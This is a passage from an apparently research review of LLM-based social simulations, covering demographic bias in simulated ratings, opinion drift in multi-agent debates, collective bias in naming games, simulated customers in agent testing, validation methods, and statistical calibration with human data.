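In the Columbia study, adding demographic facts raised average accuracy slightly, from 0.734 to 0.746. Two studies of how people rate short texts show that such an average can hide gains for some groups and losses for others. These studies used group labels instead of twins, but a twin's prompt usually contains the same labels along with other details.

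In *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments*, Sun, Pei and colleagues (2025) had nine models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, rate how offensive Reddit comments were and how polite work emails were. When the prompt named no group, the models' ratings were mostly closer to those of White raters than to those of Black or Asian raters. The researchers then asked the models how a person of a particular race or gender would rate each text, which made the predictions more accurate in some cases and less accurate in others. For example, it improved GPT-3.5's predictions of how offensive Black raters found the comments but made no difference to GPT-4's. It worsened both models' predictions of how polite Black raters found the emails.

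Part of the racial gap may come from the number of raters. The researchers compared each model's rating with a group's average, and an average over fewer people is noisier. If individual ratings of a text have a standard deviation of one point, a model that gives a group's true average will miss the observed average by about 0.4 points on average with four raters and 0.8 points with one. An unbiased model would appear less accurate for whichever group had fewer raters.

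*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) dealt with this by repeating the comparison with equal numbers of raters. The racial gaps shrank, but the order of the groups stayed the same for instruction-tuned models. The study covered 23 open models. It isn't fully independent of the earlier one because it used the same ratings of offensiveness and politeness, but it added ratings of how intimate tweets were and compared the whole spread of ratings, not just the average.

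On average, naming a group had almost no effect on the instruction-tuned models. For White raters and for men, it brought the models slightly closer to the group's real ratings. For women, Asian raters and especially Black raters, it moved them further away. The harm was greatest for ratings of offensiveness, where the label "Black" worsened the match by the equivalent of shifting 30% of the model's probability one step further away on the five-point scale. Larger models were more accurate overall, but the labels helped them no more than they helped smaller models.

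The table shows why for offensiveness ratings, which are on a scale from 0 to 1. For each group, it gives the real difference from the average of all raters and how much naming the group changed the instruction-tuned models' ratings.

| Group named | Real difference | Change in the models' ratings |
|---|---|---|
| White | −0.018 | −0.026 |
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 |
| Man | +0.006 | −0.004 |
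| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 |

Black raters rated the comments 0.070 more offensive than White raters did, but the labels produced a difference of 0.106 in the models' ratings. Women and men gave nearly identical ratings, but the labels produced a difference of 0.043. Asian raters gave lower politeness ratings than average, while the Asian label raised the models' ratings.

The change for Black raters was at least in the right direction. It still made the match worse, apparently because the models already rated the comments as more offensive than these raters did, and the label raised the models' ratings further. A researcher who first corrected for the models' generally high ratings might find that the label helped, though it would still exaggerate the difference.

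In pretrained models without instruction tuning, naming a group improved the match with people's ratings for every race and gender. Occhipinti and colleagues therefore suspect that instruction tuning causes the uneven effect. Using pretrained models instead would be a poor solution, because they matched people's ratings much less well to begin with. Asking raters for a little more information is more promising. Occhipinti and colleagues cite earlier research in which a person's past ratings or stated values predicted their judgments better than demographic labels did.

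## Simulations in which agents interact

When simulated people talk to one another, small errors can build up from round to round. Suppose that in every round, an agent moves from its assigned opinion towards the answer the model would give without a persona, covering a tenth of the remaining distance. This shift would barely show in a survey where each agent answers once, but after ten rounds the agent would have covered 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%, of the distance.

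### Debates between simulated partisans

Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, found a drift of this kind. They had a model write life stories for 40 Republicans and 40 Democrats, including their positions on gun violence, racism, climate change and illegal immigration. They also created a Default agent, prompted only with "You are an American", and used its answers to measure the model's own leaning. A Republican, a Democrat and the Default agent then took turns speaking, and before each turn the agent received its life story, the topic and the conversation so far.

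Before the debate and after every round, each agent rated how serious a problem the topic was, from 0 to 10. The researchers kept these ratings out of the conversation, so no agent saw the others' ratings or its own earlier ones. They ran 40 debates on each topic, with different characters, and averaged the ratings.

With GPT-3.5, the Default agent's ratings stayed nearly constant, and the partisan agents' ratings moved towards them, mostly in the first round. On three of the topics, the Default agent leaned Democratic, and the Republicans' ratings moved a lot towards its position. On illegal immigration, it leaned towards neither party, and both parties' ratings moved towards the middle.

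The same drift appeared when the Default agent took no part, so that agent wasn't persuading the others. Pairs of Republican agents and pairs of Democratic agents also became more moderate as they talked to each other. Taubenfeld and colleagues contrast this with an experiment in England in which discussions among supporters of the same party made their opinions more polarised.

### Changing the model but not the characters

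So far, this shows only that the direction of the drift correlates with the Default agent's opinions. Perhaps one side has better arguments about climate change, and the simulated Republicans are persuaded by them as an open-minded person might be. Comparisons with polls don't identify the cause either. If simulated Republicans worry more about the climate than real ones do, the cause may be the model's leaning, the wording of the life stories, or the wording of the rating question.

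Taubenfeld and colleagues therefore changed the model's leaning. They had a Republican agent answer 100 general questions about politics 20 times each, and fine-tuned a small open model, Mistral 7B, on the 2,000 answers. They then reran the debates with the same life stories, topics and rating questions. All three agents rated climate change as less serious than before and illegal immigration as more serious. Fine-tuning on a Democratic agent's answers had the opposite effect. Only the model's weights had changed, so they must have caused the shift in ratings.

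The researchers could also vary the size of the change. In the debate about racism, the Default agent's final rating fell from 8.4 to 5.1 after the lightest fine-tuning and to 1.9 after the heaviest fine-tuning by the same method. The heaviest fine-tuning lowered the model's score on a test of general knowledge from 59% to 49%, and a damaged model might play its characters badly. But damage alone would not explain why agents moved to the right after one kind of training and to the left after the other.

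The experiment can't show that the original debates were unrealistic, because nobody had put real Republicans and Democrats through the same debates. To fix a simulation, a researcher needs both an intervention of this kind, to learn why agents answer as they do, and a comparison with people, to learn whether the agents answer as people would.

### The same discussions among people

*DEBATE* (Chuang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compares simulated discussions with human ones. The researchers assigned 2,788 Americans to groups of four and gave each group one of 107 topics, such as whether euthanasia can be justified. Each member chatted with the other three one at a time, and privately rated their agreement with a statement from 1 to 6 before and after the chats. The researchers then built a digital twin of each person from their demographics, their initial opinion and reasons, and their first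 public post, and had the twins hold the same discussion.

Discussion made people's private opinions slightly more alike, and the standard deviation within a group fell by 0.10 on average. Among twins run on the small model Llama 3.1 8B, it fell by 0.34. One participant thought that mainstream news organisations do a bad job and still called them biased in the last round. This participant's twin announced a "change of heart" and finished at the opposite end of the scale.

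The twins moved towards their partners' opinions more than people do. A separate fault, a pull towards the model's own view, is needed to explain why two simulated Republicans become more moderate when they talk to each other. The two faults can combine, so that excessive agreeableness brings a group's opinions together and the model's leaning influences where they settle. Real groups whose opinions are far from that point would then be the worst represented.

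Fine-tuning on what people in other groups had written reduced the fall in standard deviation to 0.06, slightly less than the fall among people. Chuang and colleagues also found improvements on topics the training had not covered. Their discussions were short, though, and a small error over three conversations could still grow large in a simulation that runs for months.

### Newer models

Taubenfeld and colleagues used only models from 2023. In *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025) repeated the debates with five models, including GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-R1. They had a separate model score each statement from 1 to 7, because agents that rate themselves may not describe their arguments accurately. Republican agents again tended to move towards the others' positions, while Democratic and neutral agents mostly kept theirs.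 There were exceptions, such as a debate on gun control between Llama 3.2 agents, in which the Republican's opposition softened at first and then hardened.

Unlike in the earlier study, some like-minded groups became more extreme. This happened in three of the eight combinations of party and topic when a neutral agent was present, but not when two agents from the same party debated alone. The agents' gender also seemed to matter. When agents knew one another's gender, female Republicans were 0.32 points more conservative than male ones, except in debates with two men, where the women moved left. Bandaru and colleagues tried many combinations and had no human debates to compare with, so the gender results are only suggestive.

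The most recent test suggests that better models have not removed the problem. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics* (Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte, 2026), ten agents discussed subsidies for electric cars for 20 rounds. A six-item questionnaire scored each agent's opinion from −1 (against) to 1 (in favour). The table gives the standard deviation of opinion after the discussion for characters with firm views on either side and for a more mixed panel, whose standard deviation started at 0.47.

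| Model | Firm views | Mixed panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.75 | 0.34 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.39 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.18 | 0.16 |

When the agents with firm views filled in the questionnaire repeatedly without discussion, all of them stayed on their own side. After discussion, only 60% of Claude Opus 5's agents were still on their original side. With GPT-4.1, a much older model, the two camps stayed apart and the supporters of subsidies became more extreme.

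In another version, the agents chose whom to listen to. GPT-4.1's agents strongly preferred those who already agreed with them, and GPT-5.6 Sol's did not. A researcher using identical prompts to study whether people sort themselves into echo chambers would therefore get opposite answers from the two models. Djurdjevac Conrad and colleagues included no human groups and covered only two economic issues, so it is unclear which model is more realistic.

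Claude Opus 5's mixed panel converged from 0.47 to 0.14 even without discussion, apparently because each agent could see its own recent answers whenever it repeated the questionnaire. Agreement at the end of a simulation is therefore weak evidence that the agents persuaded one another.

### A bias that first choices do not reveal

In a debate, agents start with different opinions, and some arguments may be better than others. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) removed both complications in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* by using a naming game, in which every answer is equally good. Their populations usually had 24 agents. At each step, the software picked two at random, and each chose a letter, such as Q or M. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its own last five rounds. Its prompt described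 a game with one partner and never mentioned a population.

On their first move, all four models chose Q and M about equally often. With repeated play, each population settled on a single letter, and it was usually M:

| Model | Runs ending in M | Runs ending in Q |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 40 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 40 | 0 |
| Llama 2 70B | 36 | 4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26 | 14 |

Chance could explain the result for Claude, since 40 coin tosses give a split at least that uneven about 8% of the time, but it could not explain the other results. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

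Flint Ashery and colleagues call this a collective bias and describe the individual agents as unbiased, but that is true only of the agents' first move. A Llama 3.1 agent that has failed to match twice, playing M and then Q while its partners played Q and then M, chooses M next 85% of the time. If the letters in that history are swapped, an unbiased agent should choose Q 85% of the time, but this one does so only 45% of the time. By the third move, agents choose M 56% of the time overall. Each choice then enters another agent's memory, so M's advantage grows until every agent uses it. The individual agents were biased from the start, but only in how they respond to certain histories, so a test without any history can't detect the bias.

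The same team extended the game to words for social groups in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025). They report that populations of GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" settled on "African" in 63% of runs at the smallest size they illustrate and in every run at the largest. A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small population, but chance averages out in a large one, so a slight bias toward one word prevails every time. When the choice was between "her" and "his", populations of two models settled on "her" and populations of two others on "his", although single agents of all four had started with nearly identical preferences. Single Llama 3.1 agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but the preference reversed in populations of six or more.

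The words in this game are only labels, so the results do not show how a model would treat women or gay people. Flint Ashery and colleagues also do not treat their agents as stand-ins for humans. The results are relevant to social simulation because testing each agent alone may not predict even the direction of a bias in the group.

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that the agents may be reproducing their training data. When they showed the rules to 14 models, most identified a coordination game and the best move after a match, which is to repeat it. Flint Ashery and colleagues answer in their *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) that knowing the game doesn't show an agent which letter the group should agree on, and that the strength and direction of the bias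 differ between models. This seems right about the bias, even if the training data helps to explain why the models reach agreement at all.

### Simulated customers in product tests

*Lost in Simulation* compares the simulated customers that developers use to test AI agents with real customers. It uses shopping tasks, such as exchanging a keyboard, from τ-Bench, a widely used test. GPT-4o was the agent throughout. A task counted as a success if the agent made exactly the right changes to the shop's database and gave the customer all the information requested.

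To grade the tasks by difficulty, the researchers ran each one five times with GPT-4o also playing the customer. This gave six levels, from no successes to five. They picked three tasks from each level and had people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria attempt them. The calibration error is the average gap between the two success rates:

error = Σ *wᵢ* |*hᵢ* − *sᵢ*|,

where *hᵢ* is the success rate with human customers at level *i*, *sᵢ* is the rate with simulated ones, and *wᵢ* is the share of human attempts made at that level.

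The agent succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants and 50% of the time with simulated customers on the same tasks. These overall rates were close, but the calibration error was 15.1 points because the simulation was too pessimistic about some tasks and too optimistic about others. With people, the agent succeeded 31% of the time on tasks where it had always failed with simulated customers, and 39% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded with them in three runs out of five.

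Part of the 15.1-point error comes from grading each task on only five runs. A task that fails all five times could still succeed on a sixth. If the tasks' true success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, even a perfect simulation would have an error of about 8.6 points. Differences between groups are more informative, because the researchers compared every group with the same simulated customers.

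| Human customers | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| – aged 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| – aged 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| US, African American Vernacular English, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| – aged 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| – aged 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
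| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The gap in success between the two American dialects was 11 points, and it remained significant after the researchers accounted for age, education and experience with AI. It was 19 points among the oldest participants, though only 22 of them spoke African American Vernacular English. All speakers of that dialect in the study were Black and all speakers of Standard American English were White, so the study can't separate the effect of dialect from that of race. The differences in success between countries could be due to chance.

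Suppose a shop decides to launch its agent if it completes at least 45% of the test tasks. (The threshold is low because GPT-4o dates from 2024.) With simulated customers, the agent completes 50% and passes. It would also barely pass with the study's American participants as a whole. But it would fail with speakers of African American Vernacular English, and would fall far below the threshold with the older ones. The shop would learn this only by testing with real customers and breaking down the results by group.

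If developers then use simulated customers to improve the agent, they may widen the gap, because they are fitting the agent to one unusually polite style of conversation. They may also fix the wrong things. In a sample of failed conversations, the researchers traced 49% of the failures with simulated customers to the agent alone, compared with 24% of those with people. With people, the customer was the source of 62% of the failures, for example through a misunderstanding. An agent that clears up misunderstandings well would help those customers, but this skill would raise its score less in a test with simulated ones.

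Changing the simulated customer's prompt reduced the calibration error for some groups and increased it for others. Telling the customer to be less polite cut the error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but raised it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the customer a typical local name and a home city cut the error by 7.9 points for India but raised it by 8.6 for Kenya. Some of these changes may be noise, since 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level when the researchers reran the simulation with the less polite customer. The agent's score also depended on which model played the customer. On the full set of 115 shopping tasks, it was 67% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 76% with Sonnet 4.5, so a company could pass or fail its own test by changing only the simulated customer.

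## How simulations are validated, and what biased agents can pass

A shop can compare its simulated customers with real ones, because real people can attempt the same tasks. Researchers who simulate a town, a social network or a public debate rarely have a real version to compare it with, and many check only whether the agents seem lifelike. Agents that act out stereotypes can pass that test and some stricter ones.

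### How researchers validated 35 simulations

*Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 papers on generative agent-based models from a March 2025 search. It divides the papers' tests into subjective ones, which rest on somebody's judgement, and objective ones, which use statistics. Some papers had more than one main method.

| What the authors compared the simulation with | Kind of test | Main method | Supporting evidence |
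|---|---|---|---|
| The judgement of people or language models | Subjective | 12 papers | 2 papers |
| Well-known social patterns | Subjective | 14 | 6 |
| Earlier simulations, informally | Subjective | 1 | 3 |
| Earlier simulations, statistically | Objective | 1 | 2 |
| Data from real people | Objective | 12 | 4 |
| The simulation itself, for example with a changed prompt | Objective | 1 | 3 |

Fifteen of the 35 papers relied only on subjective tests. Another seven used objective evidence only as support, so 22 had subjective judgement as their only primary method. About half included some objective comparison with outside evidence. Larooij and Törnberg count this as progress over older agent-based models, in which agents follow simple rules and researchers often only argued that the results were plausible.

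They judge the tests by operational validity, a standard from earlier work on simulating things like factories and fire departments. Sargent (2012), in *Verification and validation of simulation models*, defines it as output that is accurate enough for the model's purpose under all the conditions the model is meant for. Developers should decide which outputs matter and how much error they can accept before they build the model, or very early on. They must validate the model separately for each question it has to answer. A model that is too inaccurate under any one set of these conditions is invalid, even if it is accurate under the others.

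Operational validity requires a simulation to be realistic only in the ways that matter for its purpose. Suppose researchers simulate a social media site to test a new way of ranking posts. The effect of the ranking depends on what users share and how they react to what they see. Many such studies check whether the agents' posts read like real ones, but agents could write exactly like Twitter users and still share and react differently from them.

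Sargent doesn't discuss social groups, but the standard extends to them. A simulation meant to show how a policy affects women and men has to be accurate enough for each group.

Larooij and Törnberg found that even the papers with objective data rarely met this standard, and that almost none adjusted their agents to human data. "Calibration" usually meant rewording the prompt until the output looked believable. Some researchers had noticed gender bias in their agents, and the review gives the example of a trust game run by Xie and colleagues, in which most models sent more money to women. But according to the preprint of the review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), none of these researchers examined how such a bias affects calibration against human behaviour. If the agents favour women more than people do, adjusting them until the average amount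 sent matches the human average will leave women receiving too much and men too little.

In the version published in November 2025, Larooij and Törnberg write only that few studies engage with the question. The weaker claim is safer, since one person classified all 35 papers. Larooij and Törnberg also added advice to check results for subgroups and to test whether a simulation reproduces known differences between groups without reinforcing stereotypes.

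### Whether newer work does better

The number of simulations has grown much faster than efforts to check them. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" on 31 March 2026 returned 4,200 results for that year alone. The same month, *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation* (2026) described researchers who still present a few selected transcripts as evidence of realism. In October, *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) called validation methods "nascent".

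*LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) gives more encouraging figures, based on 21 studies from 2023 to 2025. Fourteen of the studies compared their results with human behaviour. All 14 checked averages, and nine checked how much the agents' behaviour varied. Seven of those nine found that the agents varied less than people do. Twenty of the 21 studies also tested some changes to the prompt, the model or the settings, whereas most papers in the earlier review relied on a single run.

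These studies are probably better than average, since they came from leading AI conferences or had many citations. None is recent enough to show whether practice improved in 2026. Wu and colleagues also scored each study on five criteria, but none of the five measures accuracy for separate groups, so a simulation could do well on all of them while misrepresenting every minority in it.

Simulation platforms have started to use more real data. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SOCIOVERSE2*, list 11 earlier platforms, five of which were designed to reproduce familiar behaviour and four to match real data. They tested their own platform partly by having simulated households estimate a consumer confidence index for a period after the language model's training data ends. The model could not have memorised the answer, but because the index combines all households, the estimate could be accurate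 even if rich households were too gloomy and poor ones too cheerful.

*Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) addresses operational validity directly by comparing simulated comments with the behaviour of actual users. Earlier researchers often asked raters whether such comments seemed plausible.

### Ratings of believability

In a typical believability test, raters read an interview with an agent and score how convincing it is, or try to tell simulated conversations from real ones. Current models do very well in the second kind of test. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which judges talked to a person and a model and had to pick the person. They picked GPT-4.5 73% of the time. This shows that the model can pass for a person, but it doesn't show that the model answers as a Republican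 or a blind woman would.

Sargent's version of this test, face validity, calls for raters who know the system well. For a simulated group, those would usually be its members, but many researchers hire whoever is available on a crowd-work site. An outsider can compare the agent only with their own idea of the group. For example, when GPT-4 answers as a person with impaired vision, its answers often resemble the imitations that Wang and colleagues collected from sighted people, so a sighted rater may find them entirely convincing.

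How strong a stereotype could pass depends on what the raters believe. Jeoung and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 exaggerated the Republican position on health insurance far more than survey respondents did. Raters who share the respondents' beliefs should notice that such extreme agents are unrealistic. But if the agents exaggerated only as much as the respondents did, these raters would think the agents were exactly right and that real Republicans were slightly too moderate.

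People do sometimes recognise stereotypes. For *The Impostor is Among Us*, Lazik, Katins and colleagues (2025) had ten specialists in human–computer interaction each write a persona, a fictional customer that designers use to picture their users. GPT-4o wrote ten more. The 54 lay participants could mostly tell which personas GPT-4o had written, partly by their stereotyping. They also rated GPT-4o's personas as more informative and more consistent, so a test that measured only those qualities would have favoured the stereotyped personas.

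But the specialists' personas were also invented, so the study doesn't show whether raters could tell a stereotype from a real person. Nobody seems to have run the more direct experiment, in which members of a group and outsiders rate the same simulated answers alongside real ones. Until someone does, the idea that outsiders accept stereotypes as realistic is only a reasonable suspicion.

Raters also often judge whether an agent acts in keeping with its profile, which an agent that acts out a stereotype can do perfectly. Taillandier and colleagues propose a score for how well agents stick to their personas, but warn that it doesn't measure whether the agents resemble any human population.

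A fluent explanation can make an unsound decision look sound. Taillandier and colleagues call it the "Fluency Fallacy" when raters can't tell sound decisions from unsound ones because both come with fluent explanations. They suggest measuring how often raters find a randomly chosen sound decision more plausible than a randomly chosen unsound one. If that happens only half the time, the ratings are no better than chance. They have not yet measured this, but they sensibly propose hiding the explanations and evaluating only what the agents did. For example, if a simulated woman turns down a risky investment because she is worried about her children, her explanation makes the decision easy to believe. Without it, the researcher has to find out how many real women refuse.

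### Ratings by another language model

Having a language model do the rating is cheaper and increasingly common. Larooij and Törnberg object that this is circular and cite evidence that models favour their own output. Some studies have found that model judges agree with human ones, but Larooij and Törnberg take this agreement as a warning about untrained human judges.

With stereotypes, the circularity can be complete. Suppose that 60% of a group supports a policy, that a model puts the figure at 85%, and that the simulated members answer accordingly. Now the same model scores each answer by how probable it considers that answer for a member of the group. The average scores are

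simulated members: 0.85 × 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.75,

real members: 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.15 = 0.57.

The judge rates the stereotype as more believable than the people. Real judges follow less simple rules, but any judge that compares an agent with its own expectations of the group will also tend to favor the stereotype.

Using a different model as the judge helps only if its stereotypes are different. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) reports how several recent models, including GPT-5.1 and Llama 4, rated Straattaal, a street variety of Dutch with speakers from many ethnic backgrounds, and one other variety of Dutch. Most of the models showed fairly strong stereotypes on every attribute tested. On social class, their ratings of the two varieties differed by more than 40 points on average. A judge with that association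 might well reject a simulated surgeon who speaks Straattaal and accept a simulated school dropout who does. On one general measure, Qwen3 leaned in the opposite direction from GPT-5.1, so a simulation's score could also depend on which judge the researcher picked.

### Agreement with known social patterns

The most common main method of validation in the 35 papers was to point out that the simulation reproduces a pattern social scientists already know. Some of these patterns would appear whatever the agents were like. Orlando and colleagues, for example, checked for the friendship paradox, in which most people have fewer friends than their friends do. If Ann is friends with Ben, Cal and Dee, and they have no other friends, then each of them has one friend, while Ann has three. A similar pattern appears in almost any network where some people have more friends than others, so finding it in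 a simulation is almost no evidence of how the agents think.

Stereotypes can even make a pattern easier to reproduce. Several papers cite the formation of echo chambers as evidence that a simulation is realistic. If a model exaggerates how far apart Republicans and Democrats are, its agents have more reason to avoid each other, and echo chambers form sooner. A simulation that portrays partisans accurately might do worse on this test.

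Another weakness is that some validations check whether a pattern appears without measuring its size. Yang and colleagues reproduced the herd effect, in which an early like or dislike influences later users, on a simulated Reddit, but it was stronger among their agents than among people. A test that checks only whether the effect exists would pass this simulation and miss the error in its size. The model's training data may also have included descriptions of the effect, in which case the agents could be reproducing those descriptions.

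Older work on agent-based models uses the term equifinality for the general difficulty that different rules for individuals can produce the same pattern in the whole population. Taillandier and colleagues recommend an established response, requiring a simulation to reproduce several patterns at once, at different levels. This approach is harder to apply to language models because researchers can inspect and rule out a written rule, but not the inside of a model. It would catch group bias only if at least one of the patterns concerned groups.

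### Agreement with population totals

Comparing totals with real data is objective but less rigorous than it looks, because errors for different groups can cancel out, as they did in Verasight's polls. In this invented example, the population has only two groups.

| | Share of population | Real support | Simulated support | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 50% | 55% | +5 points |
| Group B | 20% | 70% | 45% | −25 points |
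| Everyone | 100% | 54% | 53% | −1 point |

The real total is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 70 = 54%, and the simulated total is 0.8 × 55 + 0.2 × 45 = 53%. A one-point error is small by polling standards, but the simulation underestimates group B's support by 25 points. It also gets wrong which group is more supportive, so a politician who relied on it would campaign for the policy among the wrong people.

An error for B cancels exactly in the overall average if A's error is a quarter as large and in the opposite direction. The smaller the group, the smaller the error among everyone else needed to offset its own. For a group that makes up 2% of the population, an error of 24.5 points cancels if everyone else is off by half a point in the opposite direction.

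Also checking the variance, as Wu and colleagues recommend, would not help in this case. On a yes-or-no question, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the total share saying yes. It is 0.248 for the real population and 0.249 for the simulated one. On a question with more options, the variance contains more information, but when calculated for the whole population it still doesn't show which group's simulated answers are wrong.

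Having the right number of people in each group is not enough either. The first version of SocioVerse matched its simulated population to census figures. In the example, the same matching would fix the 80% and the 20% but leave the 55% and the 45% unchanged.

Testing many questions is more useful, because errors that vary from question to question will rarely cancel on all of them. But if a simulation gave both groups the overall average on every question, its errors would always cancel, and it would match every total exactly while erasing all the differences between A and B.

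The simulation in the table is good enough if a researcher only wants the total for this population. But if they apply it to a town where the groups are equally large, it returns 50% support when real support is 60%.

### What a test for group bias would need

Validating a simulation requires real answers from each group it will be used to describe. Researchers can also use these answers to correct the simulation's estimates. Following Sargent, they should set the largest error they will accept for each group before they see the results. They should also set limits on errors in the spread within groups and the gaps between them, because a correct average guarantees neither.

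Validation studies also need the right statistical test. Many report that simulated and human answers "did not differ significantly", but with few real people, even large differences may not be significant. Suppose a survey reached only 20 members of a group and 70% of them support a policy. The standard error is about 10 points, so a simulation could be up to about 20 points off this figure and still pass.

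An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof, so a simulation passes only if there is evidence that its error is small. Suppose the largest acceptable error is 10 points. With 200 real members of B, the standard error is 3.2 points, and the simulation passes at the usual 5% level if it comes within about 4.7 points of the survey. With 20 members, even a perfect simulation rightly fails, because 20 people are too few to show that it is accurate to within 10 points.

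A swap test changes only the group named in the prompt, as Neumann and colleagues did with women and men. It needs less human data, but human answers are still needed to show how much the label should matter. *Before You Poll with LLMs* (2026) applies the idea to simulated partisans who have read a briefing. GPT-5.1's personas shifted in the opposite direction from people when the statement they responded to was about the opposing party, and in the right direction but much too far when it was about their own. Gemini's personas were close to people on the opposing party but shifted the wrong way on their own. Because GPT-5.1's two errors are in opposite directions, averaging over the statements would have hidden part of the problem.

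If researchers must use raters, the raters should be members of the group being simulated, and they should see simulated and real answers side by side without being told which is which. Some biases appear only after agents have interacted, so the comparison by group has to cover the end of the simulation as well as the agents' first answers.

Cost is a fair excuse for some omissions. Larooij and Törnberg price a modest simulation in which 100 agents each have ten short interactions in each of 100 steps. At OpenAI's prices in June 2025, one run cost $5 with the cheapest model and $100 with GPT-4.1. Trying ten values for each of two settings, with ten runs of every combination, takes 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 with the cheapest model and $100,000 with GPT-4.1. They give half a million dollars for GPT-4.1, which doesn't follow from their own prices. But breaking down the results by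 group requires no extra runs if the simulation has enough agents in each group and somebody has surveyed the real groups.

### Models that are not meant to match anyone

Some simulations have good reason to skip validation against real people. In 1971, Thomas Schelling published a model of segregation in which two kinds of agents move house when too few of their neighbours are of their own kind. The agents would be content in a mixed neighbourhood, but they end up in separate ones. The model shows how a mild preference can be enough to produce segregation. It isn't an account of how any actual city became segregated, so its agents don't need to be tested against real residents.

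Wu and colleagues defend simulations with language models on similar grounds. They think the main purpose of a simulation is to explain social patterns and suggest hypotheses. Agents that are too alike can still be useful for this, they say, if their average behaviour is about right and the researcher claims only a general pattern. Taillandier and colleagues accept exploratory uses if the pattern holds across repeated runs, reworded prompts and a change of model, and if evidence could in principle prove it wrong. They are less strict about training games, where a character mainly has to be engaging.

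This defence is sound for Schelling's model but works poorly for agents with real group labels. Schelling's two groups are interchangeable. If they are equal in number and follow the same rule, swapping their names doesn't change the result, because the rule contains everything there is to know about them. But if a researcher tells a language model that its agents are Black and White, the model adds associations that nobody wrote down or can inspect. Taillandier and colleagues' first three conditions don't remove these associations, since a stereotype common to all the leading models will persist through any number of runs, rewordings and changes of model.

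A researcher can test whether the defence applies by swapping the labels or replacing them with meaningless ones. If the pattern remains, it doesn't depend on what the model associates with the groups, so there is little need for the simulated groups to match real ones. If the pattern changes, the result partly reflects what the model associates with Black and White people, and the researcher needs data from both groups before drawing conclusions about either.

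Readers have drawn conclusions about real groups even from Schelling's model, whose agents are little more than coloured counters. Larooij and Törnberg point out that the model seems to make segregation the natural outcome of people's preferences, and that it leaves out causes such as structural racism and redlining, the practice of denying mortgages in Black neighbourhoods. Readers are likely to draw such conclusions more readily when the agents have names, jobs and opinions.

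## Correcting simulations with human data

Human answers can help correct a simulation as well as show that it is wrong about a group. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, contrast two ways of using them. Many researchers check a model against people on some questions, adjust the prompt until the match looks good, and then trust the model on new questions. Statistical calibration instead requires some human answers to the question under study and uses them to adjust the estimate. The main reason to prefer calibration is that a model that replicates people on some tasks may still fail on related ones (*Validating language models as study participants*, 2025).

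Calibration is better justified, but it protects only the figure the researcher chooses to correct, usually the overall result. Correcting the figure for a small group requires real answers from people in that group.

### Predicting many answers and collecting a few

Suppose a researcher wants to know what share of adults support a policy. A model predicts the answers of 10,000 people from their profiles, and the predictions average 48% support. The researcher also asks 100 real people, drawn at random from the same population, and has the model predict their answers. If 58% of the 100 support the policy but the model's predictions for them average 49%, those predictions were 9 points too low on average. This gap is called the rectifier, and adding it to the simulated 48% gives a corrected estimate of 57%.

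As a formula,

corrected estimate = (1/*N*) Σ *f*(*x̃ᵢ*) + (1/*n*) Σ (*yⱼ* − *f*(*xⱼ*)).

The first sum runs over the *N* simulated people and the second over the *n* people interviewed. *f*(*x*) is the model's prediction for someone with profile *x*, and *y* is a real answer. Some papers, such as *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026), define the gap the other way round and subtract it, which gives the same result. The method is usually called prediction-powered inference. The idea is older than language models, and *Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) cites work that equates it with the difference estimator of survey sampling.

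The correction works even if the model is inaccurate, because the model's average error enters the formula twice, with opposite signs. If the model is 9 points too low across the population, the first term is 9 points too low on average and the second adds 9 points back.

The people interviewed and the people simulated must also come from the same population. If most of the 100 people interviewed are graduates, the rectifier measures the model's error about graduates. Researchers can reweight the sample if they know how it differs from the population. Hullman and colleagues describe a version that stays valid if either the weights or the model of people's answers is right.

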